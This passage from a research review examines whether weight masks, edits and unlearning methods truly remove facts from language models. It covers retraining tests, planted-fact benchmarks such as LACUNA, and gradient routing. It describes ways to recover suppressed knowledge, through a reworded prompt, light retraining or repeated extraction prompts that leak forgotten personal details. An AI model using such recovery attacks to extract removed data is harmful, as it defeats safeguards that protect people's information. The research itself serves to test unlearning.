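Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models encode a fact separately for different formats. They considered whether models could instead keep facts in a shared store and read them out separately for each format. If so, removing one format's readout should disrupt every fact in that format, and removing a fact from the store should disrupt it in every format. The masks had neither effect. The researchers add that a readout specific to one fact and one format would already have to encode which fact it serves, and that their conclusion therefore holds whether the masked parts store the fact or read it out.

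A weight can pass all three tests even if the fact is stored elsewhere. Suppose a model has one table of capitals and, for each country, two weights that copy the country's name to the table, one active in open questions and the other in multiple choice. Removing France's open-question weight would disrupt only recall of France's capital, and only in open questions. Restoring that weight's activation in a prompt about "xx" would bring Paris back, because the weight delivers "France" to the table, where Paris is stored.

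The search was also unlikely to select a store shared by all the formats, because removing one would disrupt the fact in every format, which the specificity loss penalises. The masks therefore show that some parts matter much more for one format than for others, but they can't rule out a shared store. Elhelo and colleagues say the specificity penalty limits how fully some masks can suppress their targets.

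The low overlap between masks may result from how they were trained. In the main experiment, the researchers trained the masks for each fact one after another and barred each new mask from using heads or neurons that earlier masks used, so the masks could not overlap. When the researchers dropped this rule, the masks worked about as well and still hardly overlapped, at 5% for neurons and 0.6% for heads. Random sets of neurons from the same layers overlapped by 0.4%. The rule therefore does not explain the low overlap, but the specificity loss could, because it discourages masks from using shared parts.

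Two masks trained with different seeds on the same fact and format would provide a better comparison. If they also overlapped by only 5%, the low overlap between formats would be weak evidence that the format matters. In GPT-2 small, Bayazit and colleagues found much higher overlaps, from 34% to 44%, between neuron masks trained with different seeds on the same target. These overlaps were higher partly because the neuron masks removed a larger share of the parameters than the weight masks did.

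The clearest sign that the masked facts survive is that masking lowers accuracy less when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. For landmarks in Gemma-2 9B, the masks lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. The researchers also removed parts they had found for a different format, choosing the most damaging ones for each fact. Direct accuracy then fell by at most 8%, while accuracy with reasoning fell by 11% to 31%. Reasoning therefore seems to draw on parts that the model otherwise uses for other formats.

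These masks were trained to spare other formats, so some of the knowledge survived by design, and a mask trained on all the formats together might remove more. Still, the experiment shows that failure in one format is poor evidence that a fact is gone. The same is true of unlearning, which trains a model to forget chosen material. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) added a phrase specifying which words in the question to focus on, and this alone recovered much of the knowledge that six unlearning methods had suppressed.

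### Recovery with a little training

Bayazit and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 small could still use suppressed knowledge after learning a new task. They used CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, each with five possible answers. They linked 363 of its test questions to ConceptNet triplets and trained a mask to suppress those triplets. Then they trained the masked model on other CommonsenseQA questions using either LoRA, full fine-tuning, or head tuning, which trains only the part that chooses an answer.

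The table gives changes in percentage points compared with an unmasked model trained the same way. The last column is calculated from the results for the whole test set.

| Training method | Unmasked accuracy on linked questions | Weight mask | Neuron mask | Random mask | Weight mask, other test questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Head tuning | 37.2% | −14.4 | −6.6 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| LoRA | 48.7% | −4.0 | +1.3 | −1.8 | −2.2 |
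| Full fine-tuning | 42.8% | −3.6 | +1.5 | +2.4 | −5.8 |

With head tuning, which trains only a new output layer, the weight mask reduced accuracy on the linked questions to 23%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The mask evidently did more than block a few sentences, because the new layer could not recover the knowledge either. But much of the drop disappeared when training could also adjust the rest of the network. After full fine-tuning, the remaining drop was 3.6 points, or about 13 questions. Accuracy on the other test questions fell by more, so this result is not evidence of a loss specific to the linked questions.

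The evidence for a specific loss is better with head tuning and LoRA. The researchers split the linked questions into two random halves and trained a mask for each. Each mask harmed the other half less than its own.

The knowledge may have stayed in the weights until training made it accessible, or the model may have learned it again from the training questions. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, illustrate how hard these explanations of the recovery are to separate. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to label the names of people, places and organisations. They then zeroed the half of its neurons whose activations differed most between location names and other words. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its labels that are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after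 two passes through the training data.

Retraining also moved the concept. The neurons that responded most to locations were concentrated in layer 6, the last layer, before retraining and were most common in layer 4 afterward. Some of the neurons that took on the concept had already responded to related words. For example, one whose strongest words originally included "Egyptian" came to respond to "Damascus" as well. A network can therefore rebuild an ability somewhere else, so knowledge found in one layer after retraining may have been in another before.

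However, Lo and colleagues' retraining data contained about 7,000 labelled location names, so the model could have learned the task again. The neurons they chose to remove weren't always especially important, either. In DistilGPT2, removing them lowered F1 from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The experiments show that a pruned network can relearn quickly, but not that it kept the knowledge after pruning.

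### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that can tell hidden knowledge from relearned knowledge. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

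$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning has removed the date, the final weights should be no different, apart from the chance variation between training runs. This is the storage question in formal terms, because it asks whether the weights would have come out differently if the fact had been different.

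Deeb and Roger use retraining to test whether suppressed knowledge is still in a model. They try to make the model forget a set of facts, retrain it on four fifths of them, and test it on the rest. The facts have to be independent, so that retraining on some doesn't help the model guess the others. If accuracy on the test facts recovers, the information must still have been in the weights.

Researchers tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using the dates of historical events, general knowledge, and questions about hazardous science. In each run, they then retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They divided the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This ratio was at least 88% for all three methods when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Guessing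 inflates the ratio a little. If the retrained original model scored 60% on questions with four options, a ratio of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 53%. Since guessing would score 25%, the unlearned model would keep about 80% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

Made-up birthdays, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning, gave a different result. With two of the unlearning methods, the ratio stayed below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. The researchers suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning sits more superficially in the network and is easier to undo. If so, planted facts could make an unlearning method look more thorough than it would be on facts from a model's original training. As a control, a model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining, so learning some birthdays barely helped with the others.

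Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can detect knowledge known to be present. They taught the model the birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they froze those layers and suppressed the birthdays by training only the upper half, which lowered accuracy to 35%. The lower layers had not changed, so the information was still in them, and retraining raised accuracy to 83%. Boglioni and colleagues extend this idea in LACUNA by planting facts in chosen weights and checking whether suppressed ones resurface.

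Failing to recover the facts would not prove that they are gone. If a method hides each fact separately, retraining on some of them might not uncover the rest. This limit matters for weight masks, which can treat each triplet differently.

Another difficulty is that categories are rarely independent. Retraining a masked model on "A letter is a type of communication" might help it complete the sentence about a message, even if the mask had removed that connection entirely. An experimenter could reduce the problem by choosing targets from different categories and keeping similar words out of the retraining set. Bayazit and colleagues did not run a test of this kind, so it isn't known how much of the suppressed knowledge would return.

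### Changing the layers that look facts up

If a suppressed fact survives because the intervention changed only its readout, intervening where the model looks up the fact should work better. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three models with seven to nine billion parameters. One of its datasets links 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or football. As with categories, many subjects share a few answers, although an athlete's name seldom reveals the sport.

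To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to predict the athlete's sport. They chose the feed-forward layers where the classifier's accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those layers to make the model associate 16 or 64 athletes with a different sport. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole model and equally large sets of model parts chosen by causal tracing or at random.

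The researchers made these edits using sentences that name an athlete and continue "plays the sport of". In multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport more than 40% more often than models with the other edits. The researchers also retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. The retraining recovered about 20% of the original answers after edits to the lookup layers, and as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing.

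Hase and colleagues found that tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will succeed. Guo and colleagues agree about tracing, but their results suggest that other ways of locating facts can be useful. The two studies also measure different things. An edit almost anywhere in the network can succeed on the original prompt and still fail to carry over to another format or survive retraining.

The retraining result comes from a single task. When the researchers changed every athlete in one sport, retraining on half of them taught the model the answer for the rest, so the test was uninformative. With facts from CounterFact, retraining recovered nothing, regardless of which part of the model had been edited. The multiple-choice advantage is more general, since it appeared with both datasets. Choosing feed-forward layers at random, or training all of them, worked less well, so the type of module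 can't be the whole explanation.

It is less certain that the edits removed the original facts. An edit to the lookup layers changes the input to every later part of the model, so it should carry over to other formats whether it replaces the old sport or only overrides it. Classifiers trained on the edited models' activations found the old sport much less often after these edits than after edits guided by tracing. But the researchers counted only the sport with the strongest signal at each layer, so a strong signal for the new sport could have hidden a weaker signal for the old one.

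Another of their experiments used weight masks instead of fine-tuning. When each mask deleted the same number of weights, masks on the lookup layers were again more robust than masks elsewhere. When the search could remove weights from anywhere in the model, it deleted a larger share of the weights in the parts that read facts out than in the parts that look them up. Bayazit and colleagues ran a similar search on only the upper half of GPT-2, so their masks could likewise be dense in attention because weights there read categories out.

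## Tests on models whose storage place was fixed in training

Researchers usually don't know where a model stores a fact, so they can't check a method for locating facts against the right answer. If causal tracing and a search for knowledge neurons both place a fact in layer 17, the fact may be there, or both methods may simply be biased towards parts of the network with large activations. Boglioni and colleagues call checking one method against another circular, because it measures only whether the two agree.

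Experimenters can choose where a model stores a fact. They take a model that doesn't know the fact, freeze all its weights except a chosen set, and train that set until the model has learned the fact. Only those weights changed, so they must store the fact. Experimenters can then test whether a method for locating knowledge finds the chosen weights, and whether changing them is the best way to remove the fact.

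### Finding a planted sentence

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, trained models to memorize 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' original training text was collected. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model and picked 1% of its feed-forward neurons at random. They trained only those neurons' value vectors, the rows of $W_{\text{out}}$, until the model could reproduce the sentence. They then tested whether five localization methods could identify those neurons.

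The table gives the share of the planted neurons that each method found when it could name 1% of the neurons in every layer.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard Concrete (trained mask) | 49.5% | 29.7% | 34.3% |
| Slimming (trained mask) | 48.1% | 19.3% | 37.0% |
| Zeroing neurons one at a time | 24.9% | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5% | 4.3% | 11.6% |
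| Size of activations | 3.0% | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

When Chang and colleagues planted each sentence in 1% of GPT-2 small's neurons, or about 369, the best of five methods, Hard Concrete, found about 182 of them. Hard Concrete uses random scores related to those in Bayazit and colleagues' masks, so this result is encouraging for mask training. Integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, did much better than chance but missed over 95% of the planted neurons in GPT-2 XL. When Chang and colleagues planted each sentence in only 0.1% of the neurons, all five methods found a larger share of them in both GPT-2 models.

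These figures may make the methods look worse than they are. Training doesn't have to use all the available neurons equally, and a method that skips a neuron whose value vector barely changed misses little. On the other hand, training one sentence at a time into an otherwise frozen model is much simpler than ordinary training, where the same weights change in response to billions of other words.

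A second test used passages that the models had memorised in their original training, such as poems, quotations and software licences. Nobody knows where a model stores these, so the researchers switched off the neurons each method selected and checked whether the model forgot the target passage but remembered the others. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete made the model forget 57.7% of the target's tokens on average. But every method also damaged other memorised passages, so the selected neurons were not specific to one passage.

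The two tests ranked the five methods in the same order. This is some evidence that methods that do well in deletion tests are also better at finding where information is stored. The agreement doesn't validate any single deletion result, because deletion tests don't distinguish where information is stored from where it is read out.

### Removing facts from the right place and the wrong place

Even if a method finds the weights that store a fact, changing them may not be the best way to make a model forget it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* using TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They tried to make Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B forget a tenth of the answers and keep the rest.

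Their main measure starts from extraction strength, which is based on how much of an answer someone has to supply before the model can complete the rest correctly. If an answer $y$ has $|y|$ tokens and the model needs the first $k$, then

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}$$

A model that must be given two tokens of a ten-token answer to complete it scores 0.8. Unlearning should lower this score on the answers to forget and keep it high on the others. The researchers blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions, plotted forgetting against retention, and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means a better trade-off. This avoids comparing one method after light unlearning with another after heavy unlearning.

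The first experiment tested three existing methods for choosing where to unlearn. Each method selected 10% of the value vectors, and training changed only those. Random selections did better than all three methods in both models. In OLMo, random selections scored 0.582, while the three methods scored between 0.508 and 0.542.

The methods might have chosen the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues next fixed the right ones in advance. They trained all of a model's weights on the answers to keep, then trained only a random 10% of its value vectors on the answers to forget. Finally, they unlearned these answers by changing either the same vectors or a random set of equal size that did not overlap with them. The table gives the average area over five random seeds, first for the non-overlapping set and then for the same vectors.

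| Unlearning method | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| WGA: lowers the probability of the answers | 0.586 and 0.593 | 0.609 and 0.605 |
| NPO: treats the answers as bad examples | 0.625 and 0.619 | 0.638 and 0.639 |
| DPO: prefers "I don't know" to the answers | 0.497 and 0.492 | 0.561 and 0.568 |
| RMU: disrupts the model's internal activations | 0.506 and 0.502 | 0.437 and 0.439 |

Knowing where the knowledge was stored made no statistically significant difference on the first measure, or on a second that compared forgetting at the point where the model had lost 5% of its general usefulness. Every p-value was above 0.3. Results varied between seeds by about 0.01 to 0.03, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but not a large one.

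Training vectors that don't store the unwanted answers can still suppress those answers by cancelling what the storing vectors add, much as an edit can override a fact stored in another layer. In a further experiment, the researchers trained one set of vectors or the other to make each feed-forward layer's output match its output in the model that had never learned the answers. The vectors that didn't store the answers produced about as close a match as those that did.

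When training changed only the wrong set, the vectors that stored the answers stayed frozen, so the information was still in the model. The model's forgetting scores were still as good as when training changed the vectors that stored the answers. Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing results don't predict edit success could have come from faulty tracing. The experiment with fixed storage places doesn't depend on a locating method, so it is stronger evidence that the place where a fact is stored need not be the best place to suppress it.

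The experiment might have shown an advantage for the right place if it had used a much smaller set of value vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, 10% of the value vectors contain about 188 million weights, which gives training many ways to suppress a few hundred answers. The experiment also left out attention weights and did not test whether the answers came back after retraining.

### LACUNA: planting personal details in scattered weights

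LACUNA, which Boglioni and colleagues released in July 2026, covers both attention and feed-forward weights and includes a retraining test. They built it from OLMo models with one billion and seven billion parameters.

1. **Dividing the people.** The researchers took 1,200 profiles of invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and divided them into six groups.
2. **Choosing the weights.** Each group got its own random 5% of the weights available for planting, with no overlap. These were individual weights scattered over the network, not whole neurons or layers.
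3. **Training.** A passage about someone in the first group could change only the first group's weights. Ordinary text, mixed in throughout, could change all the weights, so the models kept their general abilities.
4. **Teaching the question format.** The researchers used 150 profiles to train the last two blocks to answer questions. The other 1,050 were available for the tests.
5. **Unlearning.** Three groups supplied details to forget and the other three supplied details to keep. The researchers used only details that the model had memorised.

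To score where an unlearning method acted, they gave each weight a score for how much it changed, or for how far the change reversed what the weight had learned during planting. They then computed the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted weight scores higher than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{in}} = s_{\text{out}})$$

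Suppose two planted weights change by 0.9 and 0.4, and three others change by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The first planted weight changes more than all three others and the second changes more than two of them. That is five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A method that changes weights without regard to the planted set scores 0.5. The researchers tried several ways of scoring the changes and reported the highest AUC for each method.

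The tests covered three existing methods and a fourth called OracleGrad. AlphaEdit builds on ROME and MEMIT and edits feed-forward output matrices. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, can train the whole model. OracleGrad was given the locations of the weights that held the details to forget, and it changed only those weights. It raised the loss on those details and lowered it on the details to keep. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model.

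| Method | Correct tokens, details to forget | Correct tokens, details to keep | Change in MMLU score (points) | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 | 0.915 |

SimNPO removed most of the unwanted answers and kept the others, although its changes were hardly more concentrated in the planted weights than chance would produce. Its AUC stayed between 0.512 and 0.516 for all four kinds of detail and both model sizes. It also lowered the larger model's MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never lowered them by more than 1.5 points.

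OracleGrad had a high AUC because the test let it change only planted weights. Its score was probably below 1 because some of those weights hardly moved. The low scores of AlphaEdit and MemFlex also partly reflect the design. Both methods work on whole matrices or modules, so they could not select planted weights that were scattered at random. The test would be easier on ordinarily trained models if ordinary training stores facts in particular neurons or layers.

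For the retraining test, Boglioni and colleagues trained each unlearned model to answer questions about another set of invented people. They then prompted it 200 times for each of 100 people whose details it should have forgotten, and counted how many people's details appeared at least once. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many people's email addresses, those unlearned with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those unlearned with OracleGrad leaked the fewest. They take this as a sign that changing the right weights erases information instead of hiding it.

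Some results don't fit this pattern. SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad for phone numbers and driver's licences. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, although its AUC there was 0.500. SimNPO and OracleGrad tended to leak the same people's details, so some details may be hard to remove with any method. The larger model leaked less overall, but perhaps only because the attack was too simple for it.

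OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in both its training objective and the weights it can change. Lee and colleagues tested their unlearning methods on an equally large random set of weights, but no comparison did this with OracleGrad's objective. OracleGrad's advantage could therefore come from its objective or from leaving most of the model unchanged, rather than from changing the right weights. It also benefited from the separation of the planted groups, because it could not change the weights reserved for the details to keep.

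### Knowing the place without knowing where to intervene

In *Storage Is Not Strategy* (September 2026), Qian, Hong and colleagues reported a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They added invented facts to Qwen2.5 7B, storing each in either the model's own weights or a LoRA adapter. They then used a locating method to score each fact and tell which place held it. The score separated the two kinds of fact with an AUC of 0.981, though choosing between two places is far easier than finding scattered weights.

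The researchers then used NPO to remove each of 36 facts, once by changing the model's own weights and once by changing an adapter, with about six million trainable parameters each time. They scored each run by how much the model forgot minus the damage to other behaviour. Changing the adapter scored higher for 35 of the 36 facts. The higher-scoring place was where the fact was stored in only 17 cases.

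The agreement of 17 out of 36 is close to chance because the adapter won almost every time. The AUC of 0.98148 equals 318/324, which is consistent with 18 facts stored in each place, since 18 × 18 = 324. With that split, always choosing the adapter would match the storage place 18 times. The count falls to 17 if the adapter's one loss was on a fact stored in the adapter. In that case, changing the model's own weights was not the better option for any fact stored in them. The experiment shows that the adapter's parameters were much easier to use for unlearning, wherever the fact was stored.

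Qian and colleagues also found that the best weights to target depend on the unlearning method. On LACUNA's larger model, choosing weights by their estimated causal effect ranked first of ten with NPO but eighth with SimNPO. The value of knowing the storage place also varied with the set of facts. Choosing weights by a storage score was better than choosing at random on LACUNA, but worse than random on a test derived from TOFU.

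These findings are compatible with LACUNA's because Qian and colleagues scored their models only immediately after unlearning, while LACUNA also retrained its models and tested them again. OracleGrad's clearest advantage on email addresses, apart from preserving the model's general abilities, was that fewer of them returned after retraining. Before retraining, other methods sometimes removed more. For phone numbers in the smaller model, OracleGrad left 6.3% of the tokens correct, compared with 1.7% for SimNPO and 1.5% for MemFlex.

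In the first toy model, where a fact is stored can affect the result of one test but not the other. The weight $c$ copies the country to the end of the prompt, and the matrix $M$ converts it into a capital. Suppose the model uses $c$ only for questions about capitals, and the control set contains only questions about currencies. Zeroing either $c$ or the entry of $M$ that links France to Paris lowers the probability of Paris to 50% without affecting the controls. Someone then retrains the model on the capital of Japan.

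| What unlearning changed | Probability of Paris after unlearning | After retraining on Japan |
|---|---:|---:|
| The copying weight $c$ | 50% | 99.3% |
| The entry for France in $M$ | 50% | 50% |

In the first case, retraining raises $c$ back to 1, and Paris returns because $M$ never changed. In the second, the model still answers correctly for Japan, so retraining has nothing to correct and restores nothing about France. LACUNA could reward a similar shortcut. The details to be forgotten are always of a different kind from those to be kept, such as email addresses and phone numbers, so a method could succeed by disabling the readout of all email addresses. Training on other people's email addresses would then restore that readout.

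If this explanation is right, the storage place has little effect on how well a model can be made to stop giving an answer, but it does affect whether the answer comes back. Lee and colleagues' results support the first part fairly well. The evidence for the second part is weaker because LACUNA lacks the random comparison. A direct test of the second part would be to run OracleGrad's objective on an equally large set of wrong weights and then apply the same retraining attack.

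### Training a model to keep knowledge in one place

Developers can also confine knowledge to chosen weights during training so that they can remove it later. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this using gradient masks, and LACUNA builds on that method. A gradient mask determines which weights can learn from a given piece of text and, unlike a weight mask, deletes nothing.

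If $a$ is a layer's output and $m$ is a list of zeros and ones chosen for that piece of text, the layer passes on

$$h = m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot [a]_{\text{detach}}$$

The two terms add up to $a$, so the mask doesn't change the model's predictions. The optimiser again treats the bracketed term as a constant, so gradients pass back only through the entries where $m$ is 1.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter language model from scratch. Whenever the next word was "California", they restricted learning signals to one entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output vector for "California" aligned with that entry more than any other word's did. The vectors for "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", whose learning signals had not been restricted, were close behind. The researchers call this effect absorption. It probably occurs because once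 part of the network represents something useful, reusing that part for related words is easier than building another.

They used the same idea to make knowledge removable. They added extra neurons to a small model and trained it on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. On selected words in those forest stories, they reduced or reversed learning in the original neurons of certain layers, which pushed the learning into the extra ones. Then they deleted the extra neurons and briefly retrained the model on the other stories. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed the model's ability on forest stories more effectively than retraining from scratch without the labelled ones. Absorption would explain this, since unlabelled forest stories would also tend to use the extra neurons. The method also worked in a model with 700 million parameters.

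In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues described a variant called selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*. This method reserves certain weights for a chosen subject and zeroes gradients so that text on that subject updates only those weights. LACUNA uses the same principle but scatters the reserved weights at random.

With these methods, the knowledge ends up in the reserved weights because the experimenters block learning elsewhere, so their success doesn't show that ordinary training puts a subject in one place. LACUNA suggests that the choice of place can be largely arbitrary. In preliminary tests, models memorised personal details about equally well in scattered weights and in randomly chosen whole heads and neurons. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, however, they memorised too little to be useful, and they memorised more when training could change every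 weight. There is therefore no obvious reason why ordinary training would confine such facts to a small set of weights. Boglioni and colleagues caution that memories may not be very localised in ordinary models.

A locating method that does poorly on planted facts might still work on a model trained in the ordinary way. Ordinary training could favour certain layers or neurons, and the method could use that pattern, which LACUNA's random masks lack. The main planting experiments also all used individual facts or sentences. The words that gathered around "California" suggest that related words can share a location, but the experimenters had already chosen that location.

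A similar experiment could test whether the position of a suppression mask shows where a model stores categorical knowledge. Researchers could plant invented triplets, such as "A dax is a kind of tool", in the attention weights of one copy of GPT-2 and in the feed-forward weights of another, then run the same mask search on both. If the masks were dense in attention in both copies, mask density would be a poor guide to where knowledge is stored. If they were dense wherever the researchers had planted the triplets, the concentration that Bayazit and colleagues found in attention would be better evidence that GPT-2 stores some categorical knowledge there.
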